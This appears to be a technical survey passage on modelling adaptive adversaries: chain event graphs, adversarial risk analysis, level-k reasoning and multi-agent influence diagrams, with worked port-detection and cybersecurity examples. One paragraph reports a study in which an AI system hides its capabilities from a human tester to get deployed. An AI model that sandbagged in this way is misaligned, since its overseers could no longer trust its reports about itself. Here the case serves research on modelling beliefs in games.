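In the idle system nobody can hear about checks that don't exist, so k is zero. The branch for switching ports has no weight, and the enlarged graph gives the same detection probability as the original, 0.32. For the same reason, records from the idle system contain nothing about switching, so the defender needs another source of information about it. Drury and Smith (2024), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments*, face the same problem in models of criminal plots for the police. Only the perpetrator fully knows the intent, and data on a particular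 suspect's capabilities are likely to be missing, so criminologists and police officers have to supply judgements.

The shared graph reduces what the defender has to judge. The adversary can test ports 2 and 3 today, so the defender can reasonably assume that it knows the detection probabilities there. Suppose the agent thinks it has a chance a₂ of reaching port 2 and a₃ of reaching port 3. It will prefer port 2 if a₂ × 0.8 is greater than a₃ × 0.7, which holds unless it thinks it is at least about 14% more likely to reach port 3 than port 2. The defender is uncertain only about how easily the agent can travel, and has to turn that uncertainty into probabilities for the agent's choice.

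Say the defender settles on a 90% chance that the agent hears, and on probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that an informed agent outside port 1 switches to port 2 or port 3:

```
agent arrives outside
 |
 |-- port 1 (0.5) --|-- does not hear (0.1): enters port 1    0.05 × 1.0 = 0.050
 |                  |-- hears (0.9) --|-- to port 2 (0.8)     0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072
 |                                    |-- to port 3 (0.2)     0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027
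 |
 |-- port 2 (0.3): enters port 2                              0.30 × 0.2 = 0.060
 |-- port 3 (0.2): enters port 3                              0.20 × 0.3 = 0.060
```

The right-hand column adds up to 0.269. Perfect checks at port 1 have made the agent harder to catch than in the idle system.

An agent who switches faces a detection probability of s = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22 on average. With an agent certain to come, the effect of the checks is

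gain in detection = q₁ × [k × s + (1 − k) − p₁]

If nobody hears, the gain is the passive 0.30. If everybody hears, it is 0.5 × (0.22 − 0.4) = −0.09, because the checks only drive agents away from a port where the police used to catch 40% of them. The gain reaches zero at k = (1 − p₁) / (1 − s) = 0.6 / 0.78, or about 0.77, and is negative above that.

The reaction can also change which port the defender should guard. In the passive calculation, port 1 came first, with a gain of 0.30 against 0.24 at port 2. But port 2 is the weakest port, so anyone who leaves it for another port faces a higher risk of detection. Suppose the defender makes the checks at port 2 perfect, 90% of the agents outside it hear about this, and all who hear move to port 3. Detection then rises by 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.051, while perfect checks at port 1 reduce it by 0.051. To compare such options, the defender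 needs a graph with a switching point outside every port that might get the new checks. Ramiah and colleagues draw this larger graph for a defender who may tighten any of the ports or choose among them at random.

### Why the original graph is not enough

After these calculations, the defender could go back to the original graph, but would have to change the port probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.05, 0.66 and 0.29 to reproduce both where agents enter and how often the police catch them. With perfect detection at port 1, the new probabilities give the correct catch rate of 0.05 + 0.132 + 0.087 = 0.269.

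Nothing in the original graph explains why a choice made before the check changes in this way. If the defender then learned that only half the agents would hear, all three port probabilities would change again, to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. In the enlarged graph, the defender would change only k, from 0.9 to 0.5.

### When the agent can turn back

So far, every informed agent who avoided port 1 has gone to another port. If 30% of them abort instead, while 50% go to port 2 and 20% to port 3, and k stays at 0.9, the detection probability for an informed agent who started at port 1 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16. Overall detection falls further, to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1) + 0.12 = 0.242. But undetected entries also fall, because 13.5% of agents never enter.

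| | Detected | Enters undetected | Turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle system | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0 |
| Checks, no reaction | 0.620 | 0.380 | 0 |
| Checks, agent may switch | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| Checks, agent may switch or abort | 0.242 | 0.623 | 0.135 |

The checks in the last row reduce both captures and undetected entries, so a defender who wants to keep agents out should accept them, but one who counts only captures should reject them. A defender who cares about both can value a capture at 1, an undetected entry at −c, and an agent who turns back at 0. The checks are then worth having if 0.057 × c is more than 0.078, so an undetected entry must be at least 1.37 times as bad as a capture is good. When no agent could turn back, every missed capture was an undetected entry, so the two aims never conflicted.

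Deterrence may even be the main purpose of an intervention. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), the defender commits in advance to a posture meant to dissuade an adversary from a hybrid operation, and the adversary's response depends on the estimated probability that dissuasion will succeed. The solution is the posture with the highest expected payoff for the defender. Scoring that posture only by the number of operations intercepted would miss most of its value.

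An agent who cares only about getting in would always try another port if one were within reach. If the defender expects the agent to turn back instead, Ramiah and colleagues conclude that either the agent is not rational or, more likely, the defender has the utility function wrong. They suggest a utility with weight ρ on entering undetected and 1 − ρ on avoiding capture, so an undetected entry scores 1, turning back scores 1 − ρ, and capture scores 0. The agent should then turn back from any port where the risk of detection is greater than ρ. With ρ = 0.25, for example, it would enter port 2, where the risk is 20%, but not port 3, where it is 30%. The earlier simplifications no longer hold, because staying at home now has some value too.

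This utility doesn't easily explain the 30% who abort, though. An agent who knowingly accepted a 40% risk at port 1 must have ρ of at least 0.4, and would accept the smaller risks at ports 2 and 3. Those who turn back must either have underestimated the old risk at port 1 or have no practical way of reaching another port. If they can't reach another port, watching the road between the ports might keep out more agents than further spending on the ports.

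### One agent a day

Ramiah and colleagues also extend the example over time. The adversary sends up to one agent a day, and the defender installs the perfect checks and leaves them in place. The checks are secret at first, but once the adversary discovers them, it continues to know about them. They represent this with a dynamic chain event graph, which repeats the same pattern of points each day.

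Suppose an agent comes every day, the adversary has a 20% chance each day of discovering the checks before its agent enters, and informed agents switch ports with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The chance that the checks are still secret on day n is 0.8ⁿ. On a day when they are secret, the defender gains 0.30 detections compared with the idle system, and on a day when they are not, the defender loses 0.09. The expected gain is therefore

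gain on day n = 0.8ⁿ × 0.30 − (1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.09

| Day | Chance that the checks are still secret | Gain that day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | +0.222 | +0.222 |
| 3 | 0.512 | +0.110 | +0.491 |
| 6 | 0.262 | +0.012 | +0.611 |
| 7 | 0.210 | −0.008 | +0.603 |
| 16 | 0.028 | −0.079 | +0.076 |
| 17 | 0.023 | −0.081 | −0.005 |

The daily gain turns negative on day 7 and the cumulative gain on day 17. A defender who can't tell whether the adversary has discovered the checks should remove them after six days, for an expected gain of about 0.6 captures. Keeping them for a month would lose more than one capture compared with doing nothing.

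These dates depend on a constant chance of discovery, which is doubtful. Ramiah and colleagues assume that the adversary does not learn what happened to its agents until the whole period is over. If it learned sooner, the captures would reveal the checks. The police would catch four agents in a row at port 1 only 2.6% of the time under the old regime, but they always do under the new one. Half the agents go to port 1 at first, so an adversary who noticed which agents disappeared would have strong evidence after about eight days. The chance of discovery would rise with each capture, and the turning point could come earlier.

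### Does the adversary have the same graph?

In all of these calculations, the agent has the same picture of the ports as the defender. Ramiah and colleagues assume that the defender believes the causal graph is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. The two sides can share the graph without agreeing on its numbers. Thwaites and Smith defend this weaker requirement against the view that game theory needs each side to know the other's utilities and probabilities. It is much easier to believe that a smuggler knows that inspections affect the risk of capture than that the smuggler and the police would agree on the size of that risk.

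In the port example, it is enough for the defender to be right about the agent's graph. The graph does not even have to be common knowledge, because the agent reacts to the checks and does not have to work out what the defender believes.

Ramiah and colleagues note that their reasoning would fail if the agent could use a fourth port that the defender had not considered. If every informed agent outside port 1 went to an unwatched beach, the detection probability would be 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, far below the predicted 0.269. Better estimates of the existing factors would not correct this error, because none of those factors represents the missing route.

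Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, study players who don't know all the moves in a game. In their opening example, player A can stop the game or pass the move to player B, who then has two options. A should pass if B is going to choose the option that suits them both. But if A doesn't know that B has this option, A will rationally stop. The usual equilibrium has A pass, so it is the wrong forecast. Halpern and Rêgo instead describe the game separately from each player's point of view and look for strategies that are best responses within those descriptions. They also allow a player who suspects that an opponent has some unknown move to add a "virtual" move to the game and estimate what would follow from it. Similarly, a defender could add a branch for "some other way in" and guess the chance of detection there. The defender still wouldn't know what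 that way in is, but the model would no longer give it a probability of zero.

The adversary may also be wrong about the game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a human who tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see the system's true capability and will deploy the system only if its report is accurate. The system mistakenly believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, sees only its report, and will deploy it if it reports low capability. A highly capable system therefore hides its abilities, and the human refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the human's graph, where the system's best response would be honesty, or of the system's graph, where the human would deploy it. An analyst who assumed that both parties shared either graph would predict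 the wrong behaviour.

Foxabbott and colleagues instead give each party its own graph and beliefs about the others' graphs. When these beliefs are nested to a finite depth, the analyst starts at the deepest level and works back, finding a best response at each step. A defender can likewise predict the adversary's choice from the adversary's graph, and the consequences of that choice from the defender's own. This requires building a second graph and loses much of the simplicity that made a shared one attractive.

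Two sides that share a graph can also end up with different graphs after simplifying it. In the website game, the provider deletes everything that follows the radical group's decision to cut contact, because the provider thinks that neither side's payoff depends on it. Thwaites and Smith point out that the department may value those outcomes differently, and so may simplify the graph differently. The defender should therefore check each deletion against the adversary's payoffs as well as the defender's own.

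### Does the adversary ignore what makes no difference?

The defender used a second assumption, adversarial parsimony, to conclude that agents outside ports 2 and 3 would ignore the news. Under this assumption, when two reactions have the same expected utility for the adversary and one depends on only some of the features that the other uses, the adversary prefers the simpler reaction. Ramiah and colleagues argue that the defender could exploit needless complexity in the adversary's rules.

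People in experiments don't always behave this way. In a hide-and-seek game, one player wins by choosing the same location as the other, and the other wins by choosing a different one. The locations' names don't affect the payoffs, so a parsimonious player would ignore them. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal attraction*, re-examined experiments by Rubinstein, Tversky and others in which the labels systematically influenced people's choices. They found that a model of players who reason only a limited number of steps explained the pattern well. *“Fatal attraction” and level-k thinking in games with non-neutral frames* later contributed to a dispute over whether that model applies to other games. The dispute is about why people respond to labels, not whether they do. However, the experiments recorded people's initial responses, and a trained agent with time to prepare may be better at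 ignoring the labels.

In the port example, a failure of parsimony would matter less than a missing port. If every agent who heard the news outside port 2 moved to port 3 out of fear, detection would rise by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027, to 0.296, which is still lower than it would be without the checks.

A more serious worry is that news of perfect checks at port 1 may be relevant to an agent outside port 2. The agent could reasonably suspect that port 2 will get the same checks next, or that its officers have gone to help at port 1. Either suspicion would change the agent's estimate of the risk at port 2. Reacting to the news would then be parsimonious, and the defender would need to add that reaction to the graph.

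### Can the adversary influence the defender's choice?

The last assumption is that the adversary may respond to what the defender does, but does not act beforehand to trick the defender into choosing an intervention that suits the adversary. Ramiah and colleagues think this holds almost automatically in the port example, because the defender has already committed to the checks when the adversary reacts. They call the assumption potentially "heroic" where the two sides move simultaneously or in turn.

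Moving last gives less protection than this suggests, because a player who acts last can still influence the decision that comes before. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) analyses a simple game in which each player moves once, and the first player picks the branch with the best guaranteed payoff. In one example, the second player would get a payoff of 2, but gets 3 by revealing information before the first player moves, which changes the guarantees and so the first player's choice. This does not work in every game, and it relies on a first player who plans for the worst case.

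An adversary can also influence the defender through the data the defender learns from. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a defender who has one guard for two targets, A and B, and learns the attacker's preferences by watching how it responds to different guard schedules. The defender loses 1 if either target is lost, while the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time, which gives the attacker an expected gain of 0.75 and the defender an expected loss of 0.25. If the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender divides the guard's time equally between the targets. The attacker then attacks A for an expected gain of 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5.

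Gan and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the attacker to lead the defender to a maximin strategy, which is the safest one against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing the attacker, so the learning was useless. They assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence after the learning period, and they ignore both sides' losses during it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes the same trick in a game between a patrol and a poacher, where one type of poacher imitates another to get a more convenient patrol schedule.

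The port example is open to this kind of manipulation because the defender's figures of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 presumably come from records of where earlier agents went. An adversary who expected the police to strengthen the busiest port could send a few expendable people through port 1, wait for the checks to appear there, and then send the important agent through port 2. The adversary would then have acted long before the defender as well as after.

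In Gan and colleagues' game, the defender can respond by announcing that it will guard target B 49% of the time instead of the 50% that the learned schedule recommends. An attacker who claimed to value the targets equally would then have to attack B to be consistent with that claim. It would get only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly. This change removes the incentive for that lie, and the paper also computes policies that hold up against other lies.

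Knowing in advance where deception could benefit the adversary also helps. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) presents an algorithm that searches a graph of a game for motives such as signalling and manipulation. In an example where one party hires another for two tasks, the algorithm finds that the worker has a reason to choose their effort on the first task so as to influence the next offer. A defender could run a similar search on the enlarged causal graph. A path from an early action by the adversary to something the defender observes before deciding would be a reason not to rule out deception.

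Without that assumption, the defender has to model what the adversary thinks about the defender. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes the resulting chain of nested decision problems, in which the defender considers what the adversary thinks the defender thinks, and so on. Ramiah and colleagues stop the chain early, with an adversary who reacts to the intervention but does not try to anticipate the defender's reasoning. The overview recommends continuing while the defender has reasonable information about the next level, then using a non-informative prior, a distribution meant to build in as little opinion as possible, for the remaining probabilities and utilities.

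## How does a defender assign probabilities to the adversary's choice?

In the port example, the defender had no records from which to estimate the probability that an informed agent would switch to port 2, so the value of 0.8 was a judgement. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) derives such probabilities from judgements about what the adversary wants and what it thinks each option would achieve. *Adversarial risk analysis as a decomposition method for structured expert judgement modelling* (Insua, Banks and colleagues) describes this as replacing one difficult expert judgement with several simpler ones, combined through a model of the adversary's reasoning.

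### When the adversary sees the defence first

In a sequential defend-attack game, the defender chooses a defence d, the adversary sees it and chooses an attack a, and chance then determines the outcome s. Many security problems follow this order. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, point out that an employee who plans to harm an organisation typically knows about the safeguards already in place.

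The defender has a utility u_D(d, a, s) for every combination of defence, attack and outcome, and a probability p_D(s | d, a) for each outcome. If the adversary answers d with a, the defender's expected utility is

ψ_D(d, a) = the sum over s of u_D(d, a, s) × p_D(s | d, a)

The defender doesn't know which attack will come, and so has to average over them:

ψ_D(d) = the sum over a of ψ_D(d, a) × p_D(a | d)

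The best defence is the one with the highest ψ_D(d). The term p_D(a | d), the probability of each attack given each defence, represents the adversary's reaction. In a passive population, this probability would not depend on d.

To find p_D(a | d), the defender works through the adversary's decision. An adversary with utilities u_A and probabilities p_A would choose the attack with the highest value of

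ψ_A(d, a) = the sum over s of u_A(d, a, s) × p_A(s | d, a)

The defender doesn't know u_A or p_A, and so puts a probability distribution over what they might be. The capital letters U_A and P_A stand for these uncertain versions. Every possible pair has its own best attack, so uncertainty about the adversary's judgements becomes a set of probabilities for its choice:

p_D(a | d) = the probability, under the defender's distribution for U_A and P_A, that a is the adversary's best answer to d

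The defender can rarely calculate these probabilities exactly, but can estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random cases and counting. Joshi and colleagues write the procedure out step by step. Adapted to the sequential game, it goes as follows:

1. Draw one set of utilities and one set of probabilities for the adversary from U_A and P_A.
2. For each defence, find the attack that would be best for an adversary with those utilities and probabilities.
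3. Repeat N times. The estimate of p_D(a | d) is the share of draws in which a was the best answer to d.
4. Use these shares to calculate ψ_D(d) for each defence, and choose the defence with the highest value.

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives a small example. An organisation can pay 100 to defend an information asset, and a successful attack costs it 200. An attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% of the time with it. The adversary pays 100 to attack and gains 200 if it succeeds, so it expects to gain 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 by attacking an undefended asset and to lose 60 by attacking a defended one. The adversary will therefore attack only if there is no defence, so the organisation expects to lose 160 without the defence and 100 with it.

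This assumes that the organisation knows the adversary's figures. Suppose instead that it is unsure how much the adversary would gain and how good the adversary thinks its chances are. Here are five invented draws, with the cost of attacking still at 100:

| Draw | Gain from success | Chance of success the adversary expects (no defence / defence) | Value of attacking (no defence / defence) |
|---|---|---|---|
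| 1 | 200 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 60 / −60 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 / 0.3 | −10 / −70 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 110 / 20 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 50 / −75 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 20 / −55 |

The adversary attacks whenever the value is positive, which happens in four of the five draws without the defence and in one of the five with it. The estimated probabilities of attack are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. Using its own success probabilities, the organisation expects to lose 0.8 × 0.8 × 200 = 128 without the defence and 100 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 108 with it, so it should still defend.

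An analyst who assumed a passive adversary would reach the opposite conclusion. Keeping the attack probability at 0.8 after the defence goes up gives an expected loss of 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 200 = 132, which is worse than 128. Most of the defence's value in this example comes from deterring attacks.

Five draws are far too few for a real decision. If the adversary had not attacked the undefended asset in one more of the five draws, the estimate would have been 0.6 and the expected loss without the defence 96, which would have changed the recommendation. The standard error of the 0.8 estimate is about 0.18 with five draws and would be about 0.004 with ten thousand.

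In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) apply the method to a document-management company with 60 people and 90 computers. The company has to choose security controls and an insurance policy, and a competitor that can see the controls may try to knock its service offline. The analysis uses conventional probabilities for fires and ordinary computer viruses, which don't adapt to the company's defences, and estimates the probability of the competitor's attack by simulation for each set of controls.

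Ten thousand draws for each of twenty possible defences require solving two hundred thousand decision problems for the adversary, and more if either side moves several times. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, reduce the work by merging simulation and optimisation. They build an artificial joint distribution over defences, attacks and outcomes, proportional to the defender's utility multiplied by the ordinary probabilities. In that distribution the probability of each defence is proportional to its expected utility, so the best defence is the one sampled most often in a long run. The method handles general networks of decisions by one defender and one adversary, and they demonstrate it on a disinformation war. Wang and Neil replace the simulation with an algorithm for Bayesian networks, which also lets the defender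 update the model as attacks come in. Neither method makes it easier to specify U_A and P_A.

### When neither side sees the other's choice

Now suppose that the adversary can't tell whether the asset has a defence. It has to rely on its own expectations about the defender, π_A(d), and chooses the attack with the highest value of

ψ_A(a) = the sum over d of ψ_A(d, a) × π_A(d)

The defender therefore needs a distribution for one more unknown, which is what the adversary expects the defender to do.

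With Wang and Neil's original figures, an adversary who believes the organisation will defend with probability r expects 60 × (1 − r) − 60 × r = 60 − 120r from attacking, and so attacks if r is below 1/2. Defending costs 100 and saves 120 if an attack comes, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 5/6. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the adversary attacks with probability 5/6 and the organisation defends with probability 1/2.

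*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a network, where the defender is unsure what the intruder believes. The defender draws many possible sets of beliefs from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. It works out the intruder's best plan under each set and picks the deployment that gives these plans the lowest average success. The intruder plans according to its beliefs but faces the real deployment, so the defender can benefit from the intruder's mistakes.

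A defender could also try to derive r by reasoning about how the adversary thinks the defender decides, but this leads to an endless regress of what each side thinks the other thinks. Level-k reasoning, which ARA takes from work by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, stops the regress by assumption. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent at all. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player does the same against a level-1 opponent, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* reports that people in empirical studies rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Camacho and colleagues accordingly model a level-2 defender, whose adversary optimises but treats the defender as non-strategic.

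In the asset example, the recommendation depends on where the defender stops reasoning. Suppose a level-0 organisation defends 30% of the time out of habit. A level-1 adversary then attacks, so a level-2 organisation defends. A level-3 adversary foresees this and stays away, so a level-4 organisation leaves the asset undefended, and a level-5 adversary attacks again. The recommendation keeps alternating as the defender reasons further. A non-informative prior doesn't avoid the problem. If the defender treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance of an attack is one half, and it should leave the asset undefended.

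Deeper reasoning also needs more inputs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* sets out what the defender must assess for each kind of adversary:

| The adversary, as the defender sees it | What the defender must assess | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Acts from habit | The defender's own utilities and outcome probabilities; the chance of each attack | 3 |
| Optimises against a belief about the defender | The defender's own two; the adversary's utilities, outcome probabilities and belief about the defender | 5 |
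| Thinks that the defender also optimises | The defender's own two; the adversary's utilities and outcome probabilities; the utilities, outcome probabilities and belief that the adversary attributes to the defender | 7 |
| Looks for a Nash equilibrium | The defender's own two; the adversary's utilities and outcome probabilities; those that the adversary attributes to the defender | 6 |

Each further level adds two quantities. Traditional game theory needs only four, the utilities and outcome probabilities of both sides, but it assumes that both sides know all four. Joshi and colleagues note that in a simultaneous game with n players, ARA needs n − 1 probability distributions over the other players, while a Bayesian game needs n × (n − 1). For five players, that is 4 against 20. This comparison somewhat understates what ARA requires, since each of the 4 distributions may depend on all the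 quantities in a row of the table above.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

ARA separates the defender's uncertainty into three parts. Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have chosen, such as whether an attack on a defended asset succeeds. Epistemic uncertainty is about the adversary's utilities, beliefs and resources, which varied across the five draws. Concept uncertainty is about how the adversary decides. It might maximise expected utility, follow habit or look for an equilibrium. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) covers opponents of these kinds, including some who act at random.

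The separation matters because each part requires different evidence. A defender can use penetration tests to estimate how often attacks succeed, but not to determine whether a particular adversary thinks two steps ahead.

A defender who is unsure how the adversary reasons can give each possible account a weight and average the attack probabilities. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* suggests, as an illustration, one third each for an equilibrium-seeker, a level-0 player and a level-1 player. In the simultaneous game, the equilibrium-seeker attacks with probability 5/6. Suppose the level-0 adversary attacks 40% of the time, and the level-1 adversary, who expects a defence 30% of the time, always attacks. The average is about 0.74, below the 5/6 needed to justify the defence. If the level-1 adversary instead has a weight of two thirds and the others one sixth each, the average is 0.87,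 and the organisation should defend.

Guessing the adversary's level and responding one level higher can be a mistake. *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) notes that the best response to a mixture of levels may not be the best response to any single level. For example, suppose a guard can stand at site A or site B and stop every attack there, or wait between them and stop 70% of attacks on either. One level of adversary always attacks A, and another always attacks B. A guard who knows the adversary's level should stand at the site that level attacks. But if the two levels are equally likely, standing at either site stops only half the attacks, while waiting between them stops 70%.

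*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of modelling an opponent whose level of reasoning is unknown. In its simulation, a traveller such as a convoy commander moves around a grid of 36 points, with a deduction for each link travelled and a reward at each new point. An opponent can cut the reward at one neighbouring point by 30%. A level-0 opponent chooses the best point, while a level-1 opponent usually chooses the second best because it expects the traveller to avoid the best. The traveller initially considers neither type more likely and learns from the rewards.

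Over 100 simulated networks, the average net reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. When there was an opponent, travellers who allowed for it did almost 5 points better than those who ignored it. This gain was modest, and the conditions favoured it, because the simulated opponent always belonged to one of the two types in the traveller's model. When there was no opponent, travellers who allowed for one did almost 5 points worse, which is a reason not to assume that an adversary is always present.

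### Should the probabilities follow from rational play?

ARA goes back to Kadane and Larkey (1982), who argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player should maximise expected utility given their own probabilities for what the others will do, as in any other decision under uncertainty. As *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarises their position, Bayesian rationality does not prescribe how a player should arrive at those probabilities. Whether the opponents are rational, and whether they think the player is, are empirical questions. Rational players may therefore not reach a Nash equilibrium. On this view, whether a game is repeated matters more than it does in conventional game theory, and whether it is zero-sum matters less.

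John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player who sets aside game theory's solution concepts throws away important information. Those concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all the players expect one another to act rationally. Even if the players don't expect complete rationality, he argued, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Banks quotes a sharper objection that Roger Myerson made in 1991. To predict the opponents, a player has to imagine their reasoning, but they can't decide until they have predicted the player's own decision, which is the problem the player started with. Myerson concluded that the only way out is to solve all the players' decision problems together.

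The alternating recommendations in the asset example show that Myerson's difficulty is real. Level-k reasoning stops the regress without resolving it, and can only be defended on the empirical grounds that actual adversaries also stop reasoning at some level.

Harsanyi's argument is weaker than it looks, at least for this game. A rational adversary attacks if it expects the asset to be undefended and stays away if it expects a defence, while a rational defender defends the asset if it expects an attack and leaves it undefended if it expects none. Every choice is therefore rational for a player with suitable beliefs about an equally rational opponent, so knowing that both sides are rational rules out nothing. To get the equilibrium, one must also assume that each side's expectations about the other are correct. That may be reasonable between opponents with long experience of each other, but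 it is hard to justify for a first attack by an unknown group.

In other games, mutual rationality does rule out some choices, and ARA can use this. If the defender is sure that one attack would always serve the adversary better than another, she gives the worse attack a probability of zero. She can then drop any defence that made sense only against that attack, and repeat the process. She can also assign some probability to equilibrium play as one possibility among several, which mostly satisfies Harsanyi's second point. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* lists further complaints about equilibrium theory, such as games with several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them, but concedes that none of its criticisms is decisive.

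In the sequential game, the dispute makes no difference to the calculation. Harsanyi's own method for unknown opponents, the Bayesian game, gives the adversary a type τ, which fixes its utilities and probabilities, and a prior π(τ) over the types. Let a\*(d, τ) be the best answer to defence d for an adversary of type τ. The defender maximises

the sum over τ of ψ_D(d, a\*(d, τ)) × π(τ)

Some types will choose the same attack. Grouping them by attack turns this into

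the sum over a of ψ_D(d, a) × (the total prior probability of the types that answer d with a)

The term in brackets is p_D(a | d), so the result is the ARA formula. The five draws in the table above are five types, each with prior probability one fifth.

The two methods still interpret the prior differently. In a Bayesian game both sides know the prior, whereas in ARA it is only the defender's opinion. This difference has no effect when the adversary can see the defence, because the adversary then doesn't need to know what the defender was thinking. When the two sides choose simultaneously, the adversary's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do, and the two methods can recommend different defences. Neither method protects a defender with a poor prior. Wang and Neil point out that the ARA solution depends on the utilities and probabilities that the defender predicts for the adversary,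 which may differ from the adversary's real ones.

### What a shared graph saves

Ramiah and colleagues use the causal graph to reduce the number of things the defender must assess. Suppose the defender can do nothing or install perfect checks at any one of the three ports. The adversary could then hold twelve separate opinions about the risk of detection, one for each combination of the defender's four options and the three ports. If both sides share a graph in which checks at a port affect detection only at that port, there are only six, two for each port (with and without checks). If the adversary agrees with the defender on all six and its agent wants only to get in, the defender only has to judge how easily the agent can travel between ports.

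The graph doesn't reveal the adversary's aims or how many steps ahead the adversary thinks, so the defender still has to judge both.

It is riskier to assume that the adversary shares the defender's probabilities as well as its graph. In the asset example, suppose the organisation assumes the adversary agrees that an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 without the defence and 0.2 with it. The organisation then has to estimate only the adversary's gain. With the same five draws, the estimated chance of an attack stays at 0.8 for the undefended asset but falls from 0.2 to zero for the defended one. The adversary in the third draw attacked the defended asset only because it overestimated its chance of success, and a defender who assumes that both sides have the same probabilities will not anticipate that attack.

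## How do causal games represent who knows about an intervention?

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender treats the adversary's choice as an uncertain event and assigns it probabilities. A causal game instead gives every agent its own decisions and payoffs, and the analyst works out the agents' choices from these. It also has a separate node for the rule that determines each variable. The analyst can use these nodes to specify whether an agent could take an intervention into account when it chose its policy (its rule for choosing actions given what it observes).

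Suppose an adversary can enter a country by two routes. It values a successful entry at 10 by route 1 and at 6 by route 2, and it values capture at 0. The police catch 30% of those who use route 1 and 20% of those who use route 2. Route 1 is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the adversary and route 2 is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so it takes route 1. Now the police raise the detection rate on route 1 to 60%, which cuts that route's value to 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the adversary doesn't know about the change, it still takes route 1, and the chance of capture rises from 30% to 60%. If it does know, it switches to route 2, and the chance of capture falls to 20%.

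The police do the same thing in both cases, so a graph that shows only the route, the capture and the payoff is the same for both.

### Decisions and payoffs as nodes

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node, decision nodes and utility nodes. The other nodes, called chance nodes, are ordinary variables with given probabilities. A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses, and its parents are the variables the agent observes before choosing. A utility node gives the agent's payoff as a function of its parents. A decision node has no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy, which supplies them and makes the diagram an ordinary Bayesian network.

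In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) model a deterrence problem first with one agent and then with two. A state has strong or weak forces, with equal probability, and sends its rival either an explicit threat or a vague one. The rival then decides whether to attack. In an influence diagram for the threatening state alone, the attack is a chance node, much as in adversarial risk analysis. In a multi-agent influence diagram, the attack is a decision node, and the rival has its own utility node.

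In one of this game's eight Nash equilibria, the state threatens explicitly only when it is strong, and the rival attacks only when the state is weak, whatever the message. The state's expected payoff given an explicit threat is 1, because only a strong state sends one. As with treatment in the hospital example, forcing the action gives a different result from observing it. If allies forced the state to threaten explicitly regardless of its strength, its expected payoff would be 0, the average of 1 when it is strong and −1 when it is weak.

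Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, illustrate these diagrams with two neighbours. Bob's tree blocks Alice's view of the ocean, and she is considering poisoning it. Bob can see whether the tree is sick but not whether Alice poisoned it, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice's best choice depends on Bob's policy, since a doctor might save the tree. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy to choose well, because he can see the tree's condition and the poison affects its survival only through that condition. Koller and Milch call Bob's decision strategically relevant to Alice's, but not the other way round. The analyst can therefore solve for Bob's policy first and then Alice's, instead of solving for both at once.

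The diagrams can also be much smaller than game trees. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, landowners along a new road decide in turn what to build, and each sees only the plots just before their own. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of landowners, while the tree grows exponentially. This size advantage shrinks or reverses when some events can happen only on some branches, as in the port example. Hammond and colleagues concede that a causal game does not show this kind of asymmetry.

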